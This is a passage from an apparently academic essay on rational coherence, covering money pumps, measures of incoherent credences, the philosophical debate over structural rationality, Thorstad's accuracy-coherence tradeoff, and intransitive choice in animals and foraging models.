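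Inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04) among the 125 men in the comparison. The 24 men whose answers had exactly the right ratio were, if anything, less accurate than the others, and included the two least accurate men in the sample. Berg and colleagues calculate that a survey of this size had about a 97 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of one third, but it could easily have missed a weaker one.

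This does not contradict the arithmetic about rain, which compares one person's forecasts before and after a repair. The survey compares different people, and someone can halve a number correctly while knowing little about cancer. It also tested consistency with a single ratio. It found no sign that inconsistent beliefs affected whether the men had taken the PSA test themselves. Their decisions depended more on advice from doctors and family, so inconsistent beliefs could do little harm through those decisions.

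Another study seems to show that incoherence is profitable. Arkes and colleagues report that Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 problems and measured in three ways whether their preferences were consistent over time. Someone who prefers £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30, is inconsistent in this sense. People who violated both time consistency and expected utility theory earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school.

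Higher earnings don't show that the inconsistency helped. Suppose the researchers pay for both choices in the example. A consistently impatient person takes £100 each time and earns £200, the inconsistent person earns £210, and a consistently patient person earns £220. The inconsistent person earns more than the impatient one because they were patient once. The impatient person has also done nothing wrong by their own standards, because they wanted the money sooner. The study is evidence against the idea that inconsistency always reduces earnings, but it leaves open whether incoherence can be the best policy for an animal or for someone using a simple rule.

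The best evidence on the other side concerns wealth and uses a measure of consistency. For example, one week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and a shopper spends £7 on three apples and a pear. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £7 on one apple and three pears. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £5, so no utility function on which more fruit is better fits both purchases. The conflict disappears if we shrink both budgets to £5, five sevenths of what the shopper spent, so the shopper's score is 5/7, or about 0.71. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

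Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this score in a large experiment in the Netherlands and found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. According to the 2013 working paper of the same name, 1,182 adults each made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. The exchange rate varied between decisions, and participants knew that chance would determine which account paid out. The average score was 0.88.

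The main comparison covered 517 households, using the score of the person who handled each household's finances. It controlled for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Adding measures of past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness barely changed the result. Households with higher scores were also more likely to own their homes, which the Dutch tax system favours, and kept less of their wealth in current and savings accounts. These differences suggest that they invested better rather than that they avoided more money pumps.

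Some participants also took a test of whether they check their first answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Scores correlated at only 0.19 with consistency, and controlling for them only partly reduced the link between consistency and wealth. Checking a fast answer and choosing consistently therefore seem to be largely separate skills.

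Choi and colleagues' results don't show that making people more consistent would make them richer, because some unmeasured kind of carefulness could produce both consistency and wealth. A high consistency score also doesn't guarantee sensible choices. A person who puts every point into the same account, however bad the rate, gets a perfect score of 1.

More recent work also casts doubt on whether the score measures a general ability. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Their scores were uncorrelated with the consistency of their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made decisions about risk, sharing money and food, and their scores across these tasks were moderately correlated. Supermarket purchases were more random,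 and their consistency varied with factors such as the season and discounts, so some of the apparent inconsistency may reflect changing tastes. The link with wealth in the Dutch data still stands, but it is harder to explain as the effect of one skill that people use in every setting.

Chen and colleagues got the same result with a money pump index, which measures how much a trader could extract from a shopper. In the fruit example, a trader could buy each basket in the week when it costs £5 and sell it in the week when the shopper pays £7, making £4 on £14 of spending, or 29 per cent. But the trader would have to know the shopper's plans and have fruit that kept for a week, so a shopper can have a high score without ever losing the money.

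### Stopping the losses

The pumping experiments made learning easy because the losses were quick and obvious, as Omar's fees are. After a few fees, his deliberate process could adopt a rule never to pay for a change of hotel, and if it could enforce the rule in time, the pump would stop. His choices would still form a cycle if he had to pick from each pair afresh. Another drawback is that the rule would make him refuse a move from the room above the nightclub to the one by the station, even after he had thought about it and decided it was worth the fee.

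So an agent that learns from its losses may become hard to money-pump without becoming coherent. How much incoherence remains depends partly on which losses it can recognise as avoidable. For example, someone who bets on rain and thunder when they could have bet on rain alone learns nothing from losing on a dry day, because the bet on rain would also have lost.

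## The case for being as coherent as one's limits allow

Omar can stop paying fees and still choose in a circle. He could look for his other inconsistencies, but nobody could find them all. A person may have views about who will win the next election, by how much, and what each result would do to the price of petrol. Checking that all these credences obey the laws of probability takes more calculation than anyone can manage. The laws also require full confidence in every logical truth, however complicated. If people are obliged to do only what they can do, they have no obligation to be fully coherent.

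Lyle Zynda argued in *Coherence as an Ideal of Rationality* (1996) that an ideal can matter to people who will never reach it. No machinist can cut a perfect cylinder, but the specification still determines which of two imperfect parts is better and gives the machinist a reason to want a better lathe. Julia Staffel develops this idea in *Unsettled Thoughts*, arguing that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

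A machinist has reason to make a part rounder because it will run better in the engine. For the comparison to apply to credences, we need a way to measure how far they are from coherence and a reason to think that moving closer does some good.

### Measuring incoherence

One measure of incoherence is the squared distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. If an agent has credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, the nearest coherent credences are 0.6 and 0.4. Repair changes each credence by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

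Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, use betting losses instead. They divide the guaranteed loss an opponent can inflict by the total size of the bets, because an opponent who doubles every bet doubles the loss without making the agent any less coherent. The degree of incoherence is the highest rate of loss any choice of bets achieves. The agent above loses 20p on two £1 tickets, a rate of 0.1. Schervish and colleagues also consider other ways of sizing the bets. Dividing by the larger ticket instead of the total gives 0.2, and dividing by the £1.20 the agent pays for the tickets gives one sixth.

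When the rate uses the total size of the bets, it reflects only the agent's worst conflict. Suppose that exactly one of three horses must win, and an agent has credences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 in their winning. Tickets on all three cost £1.60 and pay £1, so the agent loses 60p on three tickets, a rate of 0.2. If an opponent leaves out the first horse, the agent pays £1.50 and gets back at most £1, losing at least 50p on two tickets, a rate of 0.25. Someone who makes the same mistake about rain, football and an election gets the same rate as someone who makes it about rain alone, but the squared distance rises from 0.02 to 0.06. Distance is therefore more informative for an agent whose processes disagree about many things.

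A single simple rule can also be incoherent. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician who must decide from one noisy measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and who considers both mistakes equally bad. The statistician always uses the best test that rejects 0 exactly 5 per cent of the time when the quantity is 0. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, this test is right for someone whose credence that the quantity is 0 is about 0.76. If the standard deviation is 2, that credence is about 0.67. An instrument's noisiness is not evidence about the quantity, so someone who applies the rule with both instruments acts on two different credences in the same claim. An opponent could exploit this to win up to about 8p for every £1 that the statistician stands to lose on the separate bets.

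To measure incoherence in an agent with two processes, we have to decide whose credences to count. The bettor's two processes have credences of 0.7 and 0.4 in rain, and each process on its own has a degree of incoherence of 0. If we instead attribute both processes' credences in rain and in no rain to the bettor, each of the four credences has to move by 0.15 to reach the average, so the squared distance is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The bookmaker's 30p profit on two £1 tickets is a rate of 0.15 per £1 ticket.

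### Accuracy and the direction of repair

Moving from credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the agent more accurate whether or not it rains, so philosophers say the second pair accuracy-dominates the first. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used this idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Any incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, but no coherent set is dominated. An agent with incoherent credences can therefore know, without learning anything about the weather, that other credences would be more accurate.

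This improvement of 0.02 is the largest that any credences could guarantee. Suppose that the chance of rain is 0.6. The original credences have a squared error of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't, so their expected error is 0.6 × 0.34 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.50. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected error of 0.48, and no pair does better. A pair that beat the original by more than 0.02 whether or not it rained would have an expected error below 0.48, which is impossible. With squared error, then, the degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that an agent could guarantee by changing its credences.

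Other ways of becoming coherent don't have this guarantee:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (before repair) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose that the 0.7 came from the fast process when the agent saw dark clouds, and the 0.5 came from the deliberate process when a friend asked whether the picnic would stay dry. An agent that always sides with its fast process will move to credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. These are coherent, but if it stays dry their error is 0.98, much higher than before. An agent that always sides with its deliberate process will move to 0.5 in each, which increases the error if it rains. The only coherent pairs that reduce the error in both cases have a credence in rain between about 0.59 and 0.61. Always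 siding with one process makes the agent coherent, but may increase its error if that process is wrong.

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that a guaranteed improvement is available under much more general measures of inaccuracy. Their result requires the measure to be:

- additive, so that the total is a sum of penalties, one for each credence;
- continuous, so that a tiny change in a credence makes only a tiny change in its penalty;
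- strictly proper, so that anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others;
- convex, so that each further step away from the truth costs at least as much as the last.

They define the distance from incoherent credences to a coherent set as how much more inaccurate someone with the coherent set would expect the incoherent credences to be than their own. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, this distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of credences. Under these conditions, any step along the straight line towards the nearest coherent credences makes an agent less incoherent and more accurate, whatever turns out to be true.

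This is useful to an agent that can't become fully coherent. Moving halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, cuts the error to 0.325 if it rains and 0.725 if it doesn't, which is three quarters of the available improvement. But the result applies only to steps along that line. De Bona and Staffel describe the aims of accuracy and coherence as compatible but not equivalent, and the agent that sided with its fast process illustrates the difference.

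### When one answer is already right

The nearest coherent credences are a sensible target for an agent that has no idea which of its current credences to trust. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes an agent, Joshua, who does know. He knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which reduces his squared error from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But his credence in heads was already right. If he keeps it and raises his credence in tails to 0.8, his expected error is only 0.32. This change isn't guaranteed to reduce his error, which would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads, but given what he knows it is clearly the better repair.

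Moving towards 0.5 and 0.5 can also make Joshua choose worse. Suppose one option pays £3 on heads and £4 on tails, while another costs him £1 on heads and pays £6 on tails. If the chance of heads is 0.2, the first is worth £3.80 on average and the second £4.60. Joshua takes the second when his credence in heads is 0.2, but switches to the first when it is 0.5. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him any more, but he has lost 80p of expected value. Conspiracy theorists can be as coherent as expert forecasters, and Konek concludes that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action.

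Konek instead proposes measuring how far the choices a credence recommends fall short of the best ones, averaged over many decisions between two options. He proves that if this measure and the measure of inaccuracy are similar enough, some small step towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and choices, at least for credences in a claim and its negation. Squared error is similar enough to two other common measures, the logarithmic and spherical scores, but those two are not similar enough to each other. If one of them is used to measure accuracy and the other to measure choices, no small step from credences of 0.9 and 0.2 is guaranteed to improve both. Konek doesn't fully defend the similarity condition. He also points out that Staffel meant her theory only as a way to evaluate credences, not as advice on how to change them.

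An agent with two processes is often in Joshua's position. If it knows that its deliberate process used the forecast and its fast process used only a glance at the sky, it should side with the deliberate process. If it can't tell which process to trust, averaging their estimates is better. In either case, the agent chooses an arbitration rule using knowledge about its processes that the laws of probability don't supply.

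An agent's degree of incoherence can also change by luck. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and credence 0.5 that its barometer will fall. It thinks the barometer has an 80 per cent chance of falling if rain is coming and a 20 per cent chance if not. If the barometer falls, Bayes's rule gives a new credence in rain of 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.96, and in no rain of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the sum of the two credences increases from 1.1 to 1.16. If the barometer rises instead, the new credences are 0.24 and 0.8, and the sum decreases to 1.04. Babic objects that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents are too sensitive to luck.

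The agent could have avoided the problem by dividing by 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58 instead of 0.5. The two divisors are always equal for a coherent agent, so the standard rule doesn't specify which to use when they differ. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) therefore treats the rule as undefined for incoherent starting credences, and extends a Dutch book argument to find a property that any agent's plans for updating should have.

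### Why coherence should bind at all

In the accuracy argument, coherence is a means to more accurate beliefs. Many philosophers think coherence is also required for its own sake. They distinguish structural rationality, the fit among an agent's attitudes, from responding correctly to reasons and evidence. Someone who believes both that a defendant is guilty and that she is innocent seems to be making a mistake we can spot without looking at the evidence.

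Niko Kolodny denies that there is a separate requirement to be coherent. Daoust (2023) sets out his case in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*. When we deliberate, we ask what our reasons support, and we don't count coherence as one more consideration. An agent can also be coherent and entirely wrong. Kolodny explains the apparent requirement by arguing that people with incoherent attitudes have failed somewhere to respond to their reasons. If someone believes that a suspect is guilty and also believes that he is innocent, at least one of those beliefs lacks support, because the evidence can't decisively support both. Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter make similar arguments.

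On this view, we can assess each process's answer separately. If being near the station gives Omar decisive reason to prefer C to B, his fast process made a mistake when it chose B over C, and the cycle is only a result of that mistake. His other choices may be fine. The explanation is less convincing when reasons permit more than one answer. Suppose the evidence permits any credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.7, and any credence in no rain from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has made no mistake about either claim alone, but something still seems wrong with the pair. Kolodny must either say that evidence is never this permissive or accept that nothing is wrong with the pair.

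John Broome thinks that the requirements are genuine and that people ought to satisfy them, but he admits he can't explain why. He examines each proposed requirement separately and says he has no general method for identifying them. Examining them all could take a long time, because Daoust counts at least 25 in the literature, from rules about preferences to rules about doing what you believe you ought to do. They come from largely separate traditions.

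Requirements like Broome's apply to the person. For example, a person must not intend both to do something and not to do it. So these requirements apply to a conflict between processes only if both produce intentions or beliefs that belong to that person. They don't apply if the bettor's fast answer is only a number blurted out to a bookmaker, and not a lasting opinion about rain.

Alex Worsnip gives a general definition of incoherence, which Daoust quotes in *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*. Roughly, attitudes are incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who had them all, and was fully aware of having them, would be disposed to give up at least one. Full awareness rules out self-deception and "mental fragmentation". Worsnip answers Kolodny's point about deliberation by arguing that coherence needn't be a reason for any particular attitude, because its role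 is to exclude combinations from consideration. For example, someone planning an evening may consider drinking or driving home, but shouldn't consider doing both.

We can apply this definition to the bettor by pointing out that they said 0.7 in a hurry and 0.4 after thinking. If they then feel pressure to give one of these up, the credences conflict in Worsnip's sense. The test applies to the whole person, since the bettor has to be aware of both answers at once. But the instruction to exclude incoherent combinations can guide only the deliberate process, because fast responses like Omar's to photographs don't involve considering combinations.

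Fink (2022) argues in *What (in)coherence is not* that the definition fails even for ordinary agents. He claims that it doesn't cover every combination of attitudes and that it counts an agent as incoherent merely for having a single attitude.

### Agents that can't change one of their answers

Daoust's own objection concerns agents with limits. He imagines a thinker who knows that a claim has a 0.6 chance of being true, but can't get her credence in it below 0.8. She can choose her credence in its negation. If she chooses 0.2, she is coherent and her expected squared error is 0.56. If she chooses 0.4, which is what her evidence supports, she is incoherent but her expected squared error is 0.52. Daoust concludes that she should choose 0.4, and therefore that she shouldn't exclude incoherent combinations when she deliberates.

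An agent that mixes fast and deliberate processes can easily have an estimate it cannot correct. An anxious flyer, for example, may be unable to lower the fast process's estimate of the chance of a crash, however many statistics they read. They can still form a sensible estimate of the chance of landing safely and use it to decide whether to make a will before every trip. Lowering that estimate to match the fear would make the deliberate process wrong too.

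De Bona and Staffel's result doesn't help Daoust's thinker become coherent. Her credences of 0.8 and 0.4 are accuracy-dominated, but only by credences she can't have, because she can't lower the 0.8. This rules out the nearest coherent credences, 0.7 and 0.3. If she changes only the other credence, no change is guaranteed to make her more accurate. Raising it helps if the claim is false but hurts if it is true, and lowering it does the reverse.

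Daoust compares her to someone who ought to visit their grandmother on Sunday and ring beforehand to say they are coming. If they know they will be too lazy to go, ringing makes things worse. They ought to do both, but it doesn't follow that they should ring without visiting. Daoust thinks responding to evidence and being coherent are related in the same way. He adds that an agent may face this choice between whole ways of thinking, since, as David Thorstad has argued, the less coherent strategy can be more accurate.

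A defender of Worsnip could say that the thinker still has a duty to be coherent, but that accuracy outweighs it. Daoust answers that people usually feel some discomfort when they break a duty for a good reason, as when they break a promise to avoid telling a lie, but that the thinker would feel none. This is fairly weak evidence, and Daoust doesn't present it as conclusive.

Another reply is to apply the requirement only to attitudes that the agent can control. Daoust objects that this changes the subject, because the requirements philosophers debate don't mention the agent's abilities. That may be true, but the restriction makes sense for an agent with two processes. Coherence would then be required only of attitudes that deliberation can revise, and the agent would have to work around a fast response that deliberation can't change, much as people work around poor eyesight.

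The stubborn response is still harmful under this restriction. If the thinker could lower her credence in the claim to 0.6 and keep 0.4 in its negation, she would be coherent and her expected error would fall to 0.48. Like Zynda's machinist, she has a reason to improve her equipment, even though lowering her credence in the negation to 0.2, to fit the 0.8, would make her less accurate now.

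## When better judgement costs coherence

Daoust's thinker does better by being incoherent because she is stuck with a credence she can't lower. David Thorstad argues that agents who are free to choose how they think often face a similar choice. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024), he starts from the familiar idea that more accurate methods tend to take more effort. He then claims that methods we should expect to give more accurate judgements or better decisions are often ones we should expect to give less coherent results. This claim is about methods, not single answers.

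### Three cars

Suppose that someone is choosing between cars and cares most about price, then about safety.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

Under lexicographic choice, the buyer goes by the most important feature and looks at the next one only to break a tie. This buyer always takes the cheaper car, even if it saves $1 and costs three stars. Semilexicographic choice also ignores small differences, here up to $1,000 in price or one star in safety:

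- A or B: the $400 difference is too small to count, so the buyer goes by safety and picks A.
- B or C: the $800 difference is also too small, so the buyer goes by safety and picks B.
- A or C: the $1,200 difference counts, so the buyer picks C.

Tversky looked for this kind of cycle in choices between gambles. Lexicographic choice never produces one, but Thorstad calls it a silly way to buy a car. He concludes that ignoring small differences improves the buyer's decisions but makes them less coherent.

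Whether the decisions improve depends on how much the buyer values safety. If, on full reflection, the buyer would pay $600 for each extra star, A is the best of the three and C is the worst. Semilexicographic choice then gets two of the three pairs right, and lexicographic choice gets none. But if a star is worth only $200, lexicographic choice gets all three right and semilexicographic choice gets one.

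We can also ask whether a coherent rule that takes little effort would do as well. One candidate is to round each price to the nearest $1,000 and then choose lexicographically. Another is to subtract $600 from each car's price for every star and choose the car with the lowest result. The results are $16,600 for A, $17,100 for B and $17,200 for C.

| Rule | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
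| Lexicographic | B | C | C |
| Semilexicographic | A | B | C |
| Lexicographic with rounded prices | A | C | C |
| $600 off for each star | A | B | A |

Rounding prevents cycles because each car has only one rounded price, but at $600 a star it gets only one pair right. It also treats $18,490 and $18,510 as $1,000 apart. The last rule is coherent, gets every pair right, and needs very little arithmetic with only two features.

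Thorstad considers the general version of this remedy, using all the available information every time. He thinks this is often too much for a limited agent, and he doubts that any quick fix would reduce incoherence without adding a lot of effort or error. His objection is more convincing for a buyer who has to look up twenty features, or who has no idea what a star is worth to them, than for one reading two numbers off a windscreen.

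### The same cereal every week

The car buyer uses one method throughout. Thorstad calls incoherence internal when the outputs of a single strategy clash, and external when the clash is between the outputs of different strategies used by one agent. Omar's incoherence about hotels is external, because each of his processes ranks them coherently.

An agent could avoid external incoherence by always using the same strategy. But no simple strategy works well on every problem, and an agent with several can usually find one that suits the problem it faces. The more strategies it has, the more likely it is to use different ones on the same question at different times and reach conflicting answers.

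Thorstad's example comes close to a mixed-process agent. A shopper chooses every week between Mighty Muesli and Good Granola. On the first trip they compare the two carefully and pick the muesli, and after that they buy it by habit. Over time the boxes of muesli shrink and the price rises. The shopper notices but keeps buying it. Eventually they reconsider, perhaps only because they haven't done so for a while, and switch to the granola, even though neither cereal has changed since the week before.

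The shopper might have been indifferent in both weeks, so Thorstad adds a discount. In the last week of the muesli, the granola was 10 cents cheaper than usual, and the shopper still chose the muesli. So they strictly preferred the muesli to full-price granola. Choosing the granola a week later, despite a 10-cent discount on the muesli, would show a strict preference the other way.

A shopper who thought about the choice every week would need a quicker method to keep the effort down. If they went by quality alone, they would pick the muesli every time. Their choices would be consistent, but they would keep buying the muesli long after it had become the worse option.

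Beliefs can follow the same pattern. Suppose the shopper is buying for their Aunt Edna and relies on a remembered judgement of what she would like. One week they judge that she would prefer the muesli, and the next week the granola, although they believe her tastes haven't changed.

An obvious objection is that the shopper has changed their mind. Thorstad answers that they have not acquired a new taste or learned anything new about either cereal since the previous week. But people also change their minds just by thinking, as the bettor who settled on 0.4 did. After the switch, the shopper buys granola by habit and no longer has any preference for muesli. The case for incoherence is stronger in the week before, when they would have bought muesli by habit and granola on reflection. Even then, they may not yet have formed a considered preference for granola, though they had the information they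 needed to do so.

Suppose instead that the old habit survives, so the shopper still grabs the muesli whenever they are in a hurry. The shopper now has both preferences and is clearly incoherent, but the habit no longer helps them choose well. It could still be worth keeping if retraining it would be more trouble than the occasional box of muesli. Otherwise, the example supports the tradeoff only if we count the shopper's change of mind as incoherence.

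The shopper could also be coherent with little effort. During the first careful comparison, they could decide how much more per 100 grams they would pay for the muesli, then check the shelf label each week. The check takes seconds, always gives the same answer at the same prices, and would probably have led them to switch sooner. This method fails when something they hadn't planned for changes, such as the recipe.

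Thorstad's examples show that a tradeoff between accuracy and coherence can arise in ordinary ways, but not how large it usually is. He doesn't try to prove that using a variety of strategies is usually worthwhile, which would require tracking a lifetime of judgements and choosing among disputed measures of both accuracy and coherence.

### Accurate beliefs and accurate procedures

The tradeoff seems to conflict with the theorems linking accuracy to coherence, which show that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. Thorstad replies that the theorems compare finished sets of beliefs, while the tradeoff is between procedures for forming them. He borrows the distinction from Herbert Simon, who thought that research on limited agents should examine how they deliberate as well as what they conclude.

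Another of Thorstad's examples helps show how both can be true. An agent has to judge which of two cities is larger, using five clues in order of reliability. A higher score on a clue suggests a larger city.

| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clue 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clue 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clue 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A simple rule called "take the best" stops at the first clue that separates the two cities being compared. It picks C as larger than both A and B on clue 1, and B as larger than A on clue 2. These judgements are consistent, but the rule lets one clue outweigh all the others. A more cautious rule stops only when one city is two clues ahead. It picks A over B after five clues, B over C after four, and C over A after two, so its judgements form a cycle.

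Suppose the true order, from largest to smallest, is A, B, C, and that the agent has credence 0.9 in every judgement it reaches. We can then compare the squared errors of three sets of credences:

| | A larger than B | B larger than C | C larger than A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.43 |
| Two clues ahead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Nearest coherent credences to "two clues ahead" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

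The credences from the cautious rule are incoherent because they add up to 2.7, and at most two of the three claims can be true. The nearest coherent credences are more accurate, as the theorems require. But an agent that becomes coherent by going back to "take the best" ends up with different credences, and its error nearly triples. To get the smallest error in the table, it has to use the cautious rule, notice the cycle, and repair it.

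As with the cars, the agent could be fully coherent, here by adding up all five scores for each city. The totals are 6, 5 and 2, which puts the cities in the right order. But to compare only A and C, the agent would have to look at five clues instead of two.

### What defenders of coherence can say

Kolodny and his opponents mostly agree that an agent without limits would be coherent, and disagree about why. Thorstad points out that when agents have limits, the two sides can also disagree about what an agent should do. He sees three options for someone who thinks that agents must be as coherent as their limits allow:

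- They can treat this as a requirement of structural rationality, without claiming that agents ought to satisfy it. An agent that gives up some coherence for accuracy then violates the requirement, but may deserve praise for doing so.
- They can insist that agents ought to pursue coherence whatever it costs. They then have to explain why anyone should want coherence more than accurate beliefs and good decisions.
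- They can accept that rationality balances coherence against accuracy and the quality of decisions. They then have to say how much each counts, and why accuracy shouldn't always win.

A referee suggested a fourth option, which is to choose a broad strategy on other grounds and then carry it out as coherently as possible. Thorstad isn't opposed, but he doubts that coherence should have complete priority even at that stage. I think this is the most attractive of the four, because an agent following it would make the repair in the last row of the table without going back to "take the best".

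But it does require the agent to find the clashes among its beliefs. Arkes and colleagues note that checking n beliefs in pairs takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for 1,000 beliefs. Checking pairs would still miss the cycle of cities, where any two of the three judgements are consistent but all three together are not.

In a shorter essay, *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad argues that psychologists can't infer that people are irrational just because they give incoherent answers in an experiment. They may be using a method that strikes the best balance available to them. To show irrationality, an experimenter would also need to identify a better method the participants could have used. The rule that takes $600 off for every star might be such a method for the car buyer.

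### Simpler minds

Thorstad thinks the tradeoff also arises from complexity. An agent that can use a lot of information has to select which information to use, and an agent with demanding methods has to limit how often it uses them. The car buyer considers safety only when prices are close, and the cereal shopper deliberates only occasionally. A creature that always responded to the same few features in the same way would avoid both kinds of incoherence.

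The psychologist Keith Stanovich used this idea in 2013 to explain why other animals seem to violate the axioms less often than people do. Consistency is harder for people because they take in more of the context of a choice, attach symbolic meaning to their acts, and have preferences about their own preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want cigarettes. Stanovich also suggested that people induced to rely on fast thinking alone might be more consistent than people who mix it with deliberation, in which case adding a better process can make an agent less coherent.

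Some of the evidence that better judgement can reduce coherence is weaker than it looks. In *Cognition and Rationality*, Zilhão describes an experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers as unfair, while chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero and so behaved more like the self-interested agents of economics textbooks. But a person who values fairness can reject a low offer without violating any coherence axiom.

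Tests of transitivity are more relevant, and their results are mixed. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees and slime moulds. In one experiment, male fruit flies ranked females from ten inbred strains without a cycle. Yet *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a robust cycle in the same species of worm, which preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers ruled out the explanation that different worms had different rankings, and traced the cycle to effects within single sensory neurons, which shows that even a simple animal can be incoherent.

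The human side of the contrast is also uncertain, at least for transitivity, since Regenwetter and colleagues found little sign of cyclic preferences in people. Stanovich's explanation may work better for framing effects, in which a choice changes with the wording. According to Thorstad, researchers have found such effects in bonobos, chimpanzees and starlings, but no credible incoherence in plants. However, they have spent far more time looking for incoherence in people.

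Zilhão disputes Stanovich's assumption that natural selection would normally produce consistent choosers and that human complexity got in the way. Zilhão argues that maximising biological fitness doesn't ensure consistent choices in any species, so human incoherence may not be an exception that needs explaining. The argument relies partly on foraging models in which the fittest animal chooses in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A.

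### Foraging in winter

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, constructed one of these models. An animal has to survive the winter without starving or falling prey to a predator. It uses one unit of energy in each period, can store at most 40 units, and dies if its reserves reach zero. In each period it feeds at one of two patches. Arkes and colleagues give these figures for the three patches in the model:

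| Patch | Chance of finding 2 units of food | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.00001 |

If the animal has between 15 and 38 units in reserve, its best choices are B over A, C over B, and A over C. C always beats B because it has more food and the same danger. The puzzle is why the animal should accept the danger to feed at B instead of A, but not to feed at C, which has even more food.

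Changes in hunger can't explain the cycle. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), point out that an option's value depends on the chooser's state, so a hungry animal and a full one may rank the same options differently. But here the animal can have the same reserves, say 15 units, in all three choices.

Houston and colleagues' explanation is that an option the animal doesn't take now can insure it against bad luck later. At C, it gains a unit three times in four and otherwise loses one. If we ignore the limit on reserves, an animal that starts with 15 units and always feeds at C has a (1/3)¹⁵ chance of ever starving, or about one in 14 million. At B, the chance is (0.45/0.55)¹⁵, or about one in 20. An animal that can fall back on C can therefore stay safely at A until its reserves are quite low.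 If it can fall back only on B, it recovers slowly, so it has to start feeding there while its reserves are still high.

The cycle disappears if we include these future options in the outcomes. Let V(r) be the animal's chance of surviving the winter with reserves r, given the patches it will be able to use later. A patch where it finds food with probability p and dies with probability q is then worth

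(1 − q) · [p · V(r + 1) + (1 − p) · V(r − 1)]

If the same patches will be available later whichever pair the animal faces now, V is the same in all three comparisons. Each patch then has a single value, and choosing the higher value can't produce a cycle. In the model, V varies because the pair available now will also be the pair available later, so "feeding at A" covers two different outcomes, one where B is the future alternative and one where C is.

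Arkes and colleagues conclude that transitivity can't be a universal standard of rational behaviour, since an animal that obeyed it would be worse off. That follows only if we describe the outcomes by the patch alone. A commenter on *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* similarly objects to reading "prefers A to B" as if it meant "under all circumstances". Zilhão warns that consistency becomes trivial if we keep redescribing options to save it. But including the patches available later isn't arbitrary, because the animal's survival depends on them. This description could also be proved wrong, since it predicts that the cycle will disappear if the future patches are held fixed.

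Future opportunities can also affect people's choices. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Say that house A would earn £10,000 in two months and house B £40,000 in six. If similar houses are always for sale, B is the better choice because it earns more per month. But suppose that house C, which would earn £60,000 in four months, is coming up for sale in two months and will sell at once. The developer should then buy A first and C next, earning £70,000 in the six months that B would take to earn £40,000.

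The developer can work this out, but a foraging animal may have only a fast rule that treats the current pair of patches as a sign of what will be available later. The rule works well where pairs last. If an experimenter changed the pair every few minutes, the animal would keep choosing in a cycle, although its future options would no longer justify the cycle. The car buyer can't appeal to future options if they buy one car and keep it, because the cars they turn down don't affect what they can do later.

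## Judging the procedure instead of its outputs

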